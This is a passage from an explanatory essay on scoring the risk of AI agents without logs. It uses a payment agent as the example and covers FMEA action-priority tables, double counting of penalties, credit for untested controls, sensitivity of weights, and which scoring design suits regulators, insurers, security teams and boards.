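The car industry has moved away from multiplying the ratings. In June 2019, the American and German industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaces the priority number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three ratings and gets High, Medium or Low. The tables give severity the most weight and detection the least, so Barsalou's threat to life is High and the barely noticeable fault is Low. If the result is High, the team must act or explain in writing why existing measures are enough. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) introduced the same method, although Barsalou notes that the standard still allows the old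 one. Multiplication is also still used in other fields. In radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses it while listing its flaws.

The tables fix the ties, but they could mislead a reviewer of unlogged agents. A failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1 gets a Low for any detection rating from 1 to 10. That makes sense for a car part with years of test data, but without logs a company may have no grounds for rating an agent's failures as that rare. The company should allow an occurrence of 1 only with evidence.

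The 2019 handbook also added a version of FMEA for systems that monitor themselves in use, which fits an agent more closely. As Quality Training Portal explains, a monitoring rating replaces the detection rating, and the benefit comes from a response that prevents the failure's effect or reduces it. A design without monitoring and response doesn't need this analysis. A log that nobody acts on would therefore get no credit, as in FAIR-CAM's folded-in calculation.

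### Writing the rule in five steps

A company can combine these designs if it takes the decisions in the right order.

**Step 1** is to list what each log is used for, rather than what it contains. This table does so for the payment agent.

| Record | What somebody does with it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, reviewed every two hours | Stops harmful payments | Loss per harmful payment |
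| Decisions of the permission check | Finds and repairs a broken check | Number of payments that get through |
| Who instructed the agent | Discourages misuse by staff | Number of attempts |
| Invoices and emails the agent read | Estimates how often people try to fool it | Confidence grade |

Somebody outside the team should look for gaps in the list. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics and compared the results with 22 reported incidents. The teams had not foreseen nine of the incidents, seven of which were doses that staff had left out. The same could easily happen with an agent, because people think of the bad payments it might make before the invoices it might fail to pay.

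**2. Each effect belongs in one factor.** A log can count in several factors if its effects are distinct. For example, the payment log may also reveal a broken permission check. But a reviewer who has counted slower detection of harmful payments under loss per payment shouldn't count it again under autonomy, opacity or governance.

**3. Decide the default for missing evidence.** Half credit rewards exaggeration. Agent B's owner claims its controls are 50% effective and gets credit for 25%, which gives a score of 60. If the controls are only 10% effective, a test would raise the score to 72, so an owner who suspects this will avoid testing. The auditors' rule of giving no credit without evidence removes that incentive, since no test can make the score worse. If a company thinks zero credit is too harsh for its existing agents, it could allow half credit for three months while owners arrange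 the tests.

**4. Report the uncertainty.** The reviewer should give the score as a range, add the confidence grade, and name the missing fact that matters most. For Agent B, the reviewer could write a single line: "The score is 40 if the controls work as claimed and 80 if they don't, and nobody has tested them."

**5. Set any minimum requirement.** This step comes last because the list of uses shows which logs are worth requiring. If most harmful payments go through one bank portal, requiring the portal's records will do more good than requiring 90% of all actions to leave a log. The rule should also name the person who can grant exceptions and give each exception an end date.

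### Switching one log off

The best test for double counting is to take a finished assessment, pretend that one log has disappeared, and see which factors change. Suppose staff use the payment agent's log to spot harmful payments and to notice when the permission check breaks. With the figures used earlier, switching it off has these effects:

| | Log on | Log off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful payments that get through in a year | 2.2 | 5.9 |
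| Loss per harmful payment | €58,880 | €200,000 |
| Loss per year | €128,000 | €1.19 million |

To find out whether the two factors that changed are distinct effects, the reviewer should look for a realistic situation in which only one changes. Here, the company could send a forbidden test payment every morning. It would then find a broken check quickly even without the log. About 2.2 harmful payments would get through, and the loss would be €435,000. The two factors therefore measure different things, and the score should include both.

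Now suppose the scheme also adds €200,000 for "opacity" when the log is switched off. The reviewer should ask what loss to the company this covers that the first two factors leave out. If harmful payments run for longer, the loss per payment already includes that. If nobody knows how many attempts there are, that uncertainty belongs in the confidence grade. If the log would have helped the company recover money from a supplier's bank afterwards, the extra charge could be legitimate, but the reviewer should replace the €200,000 with an estimate of that money.

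Schemes with many general dimensions are particularly likely to fail this test. Satta Chiris and Mishra compared eleven governance frameworks and found accountability in all of them and human oversight in nine, with transparency also among the most common. A reviewer could reasonably penalize an agent without logs under all three. In a scheme with ten equally weighted dimensions, raising each of these three by 0.5 adds 15 points to the score. This is as large as the first reviewer's penalty, even though nobody decided to impose one.

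A company that has already scored many agents can also look for duplicate factors by comparing their ratings. Krisper points out that two factors that always have the same value contain no more information than one of them. If "opacity" and "weak monitoring" get matching ratings for 48 out of 50 agents, the company should examine that pair first. The match doesn't prove they are duplicates, because a careless team may neglect logging and monitoring separately. Switching off one log in a single assessment will usually show whether they are.

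### Turning on a log that nobody reads

The next test reverses the previous one. The reviewer adds a complete log to an agent, assumes that nobody will ever look at it, and scores the agent again. The score should barely change, but both of the simple rules fail this test.

| Agent | Change with the penalty rule | Change with half credit | Change in actual harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −15 | −2.5 | About 0 |
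| B | −15 | −20 | About 0 |
| D | −15 | 0 | About 0 |

Half credit does worse than the penalty for Agent B, even though folding missing visibility into control credit is supposed to reflect how controls work. This happens because the rule restores full credit as soon as logs exist. It should restore full credit only after somebody has used the logs to confirm that the controls work. With that correction, turning on the log leaves Agent B at 60, and a successful test of its controls lowers its score to 40.

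"Barely" leaves room for the small credit that an unread log deserves for its use after an incident.

The test is worth repeating with a person who reads the log but has no authority to stop the agent. If the score falls a long way, the rule gives credit for reading the log rather than for being able to intervene. That can still be correct if the log helps staff discover a broken permission check and someone else can repair it.

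### Changing the weights

Any unmeasured weight could reasonably have been different, so the reviewer should vary it and check how the ranking and severity bands change. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer sample bands of 0–30 for Low, 30–60 for Medium and 60–100 for High, with a score of exactly 60 counting as High. This table applies them to the four agents.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
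|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty of 10 | 15 | 50, Medium | 24 | 90 |
| Penalty of 15 | 20 | 55, Medium | 24 | 95 |
| Penalty of 20 | 25 | 60, High | 24 | 100 |
| Three-quarters credit | 6.25 | 50, Medium | 24 | 80 |
| Half credit | 7.5 | 60, High | 24 | 80 |
| Quarter credit | 8.75 | 70, High | 24 | 80 |

The ranking holds at all three levels of credit, but with a penalty above 19 points, the harmless Agent A overtakes Agent C. A reviewer who wants to keep the penalty should therefore be able to justify choosing 15 points over 20, which seems hard to do.

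Agents A, C and D keep their bands under every rule, but Agent B changes band under both designs. If every credit from zero to 100% were equally likely to be right, Agent B would have a 50% chance of being rated High. The company should test Agent B's controls rather than argue about the weight, because a test would replace the disputed weight with a measurement.

The method of averaging can matter as much as the weights. Satta Chiris and Mishra allow a company to weight every dimension equally or by the number of contexts in which it applies. Suppose an agent rates 0.9 for transparency in one context and 0.3 for financial harm in each of four contexts. Equal weights give a score of 60 (High), while weighting by contexts gives 42 (Medium). If a company can't explain why it chose one method, it shouldn't let an approval depend on the difference between the two scores.

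### Who needs which design

A minimum requirement usually suits regulators best. Regulators have to treat thousands of companies alike and can't check each one's estimate of how well its staff recognise forged invoices, but an inspector can ask to see six months of logs. The drawback is that some harmless agents will need logs they don't really use. The EU limits this by applying its duties only to high-risk systems.

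An insurer needs an expected loss, so folding in suits it better. With reviews every two hours, the payment agent loses about €118,000 a year at 90% visibility and €306,000 at 30%. An insurer that has equal numbers of both kinds of company and can't tell them apart has to charge at least €212,000. Companies with good logs may then find the policy too expensive, leaving the insurer with customers who cost it €306,000 each. It therefore has a strong reason to pay for tests, or to charge more until a company provides test results. The extra charge penalises missing visibility, much as the Basel rule penalises opaque funds. It is a reasonable price, even though it would be wrong as a forecast of the loss.

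To decide what to repair next, a security team needs separate ratings for visibility, detection and response, or a priority table that turns those ratings into actions. A total of 60 is little help with that decision. Barsalou notes that action priority ranks what to do, not how much risk there is. So a team can use the table to plan its month, but it shouldn't send the results to the board as a ranking of the company's most dangerous agents.

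A board has little time for each agent and usually must approve it, refuse it or ask for more work. It needs the residual risk as a range, preferably in money, with the confidence grade beside it. It also needs a list of any agents running under an exception to the minimum requirement. For Agent B, directors who saw only a score of 55 or 60 might spend the meeting discussing whether that was acceptable. If they saw "40 to 80, claimed", they could ask for the controls to be tested and decide at the next meeting.
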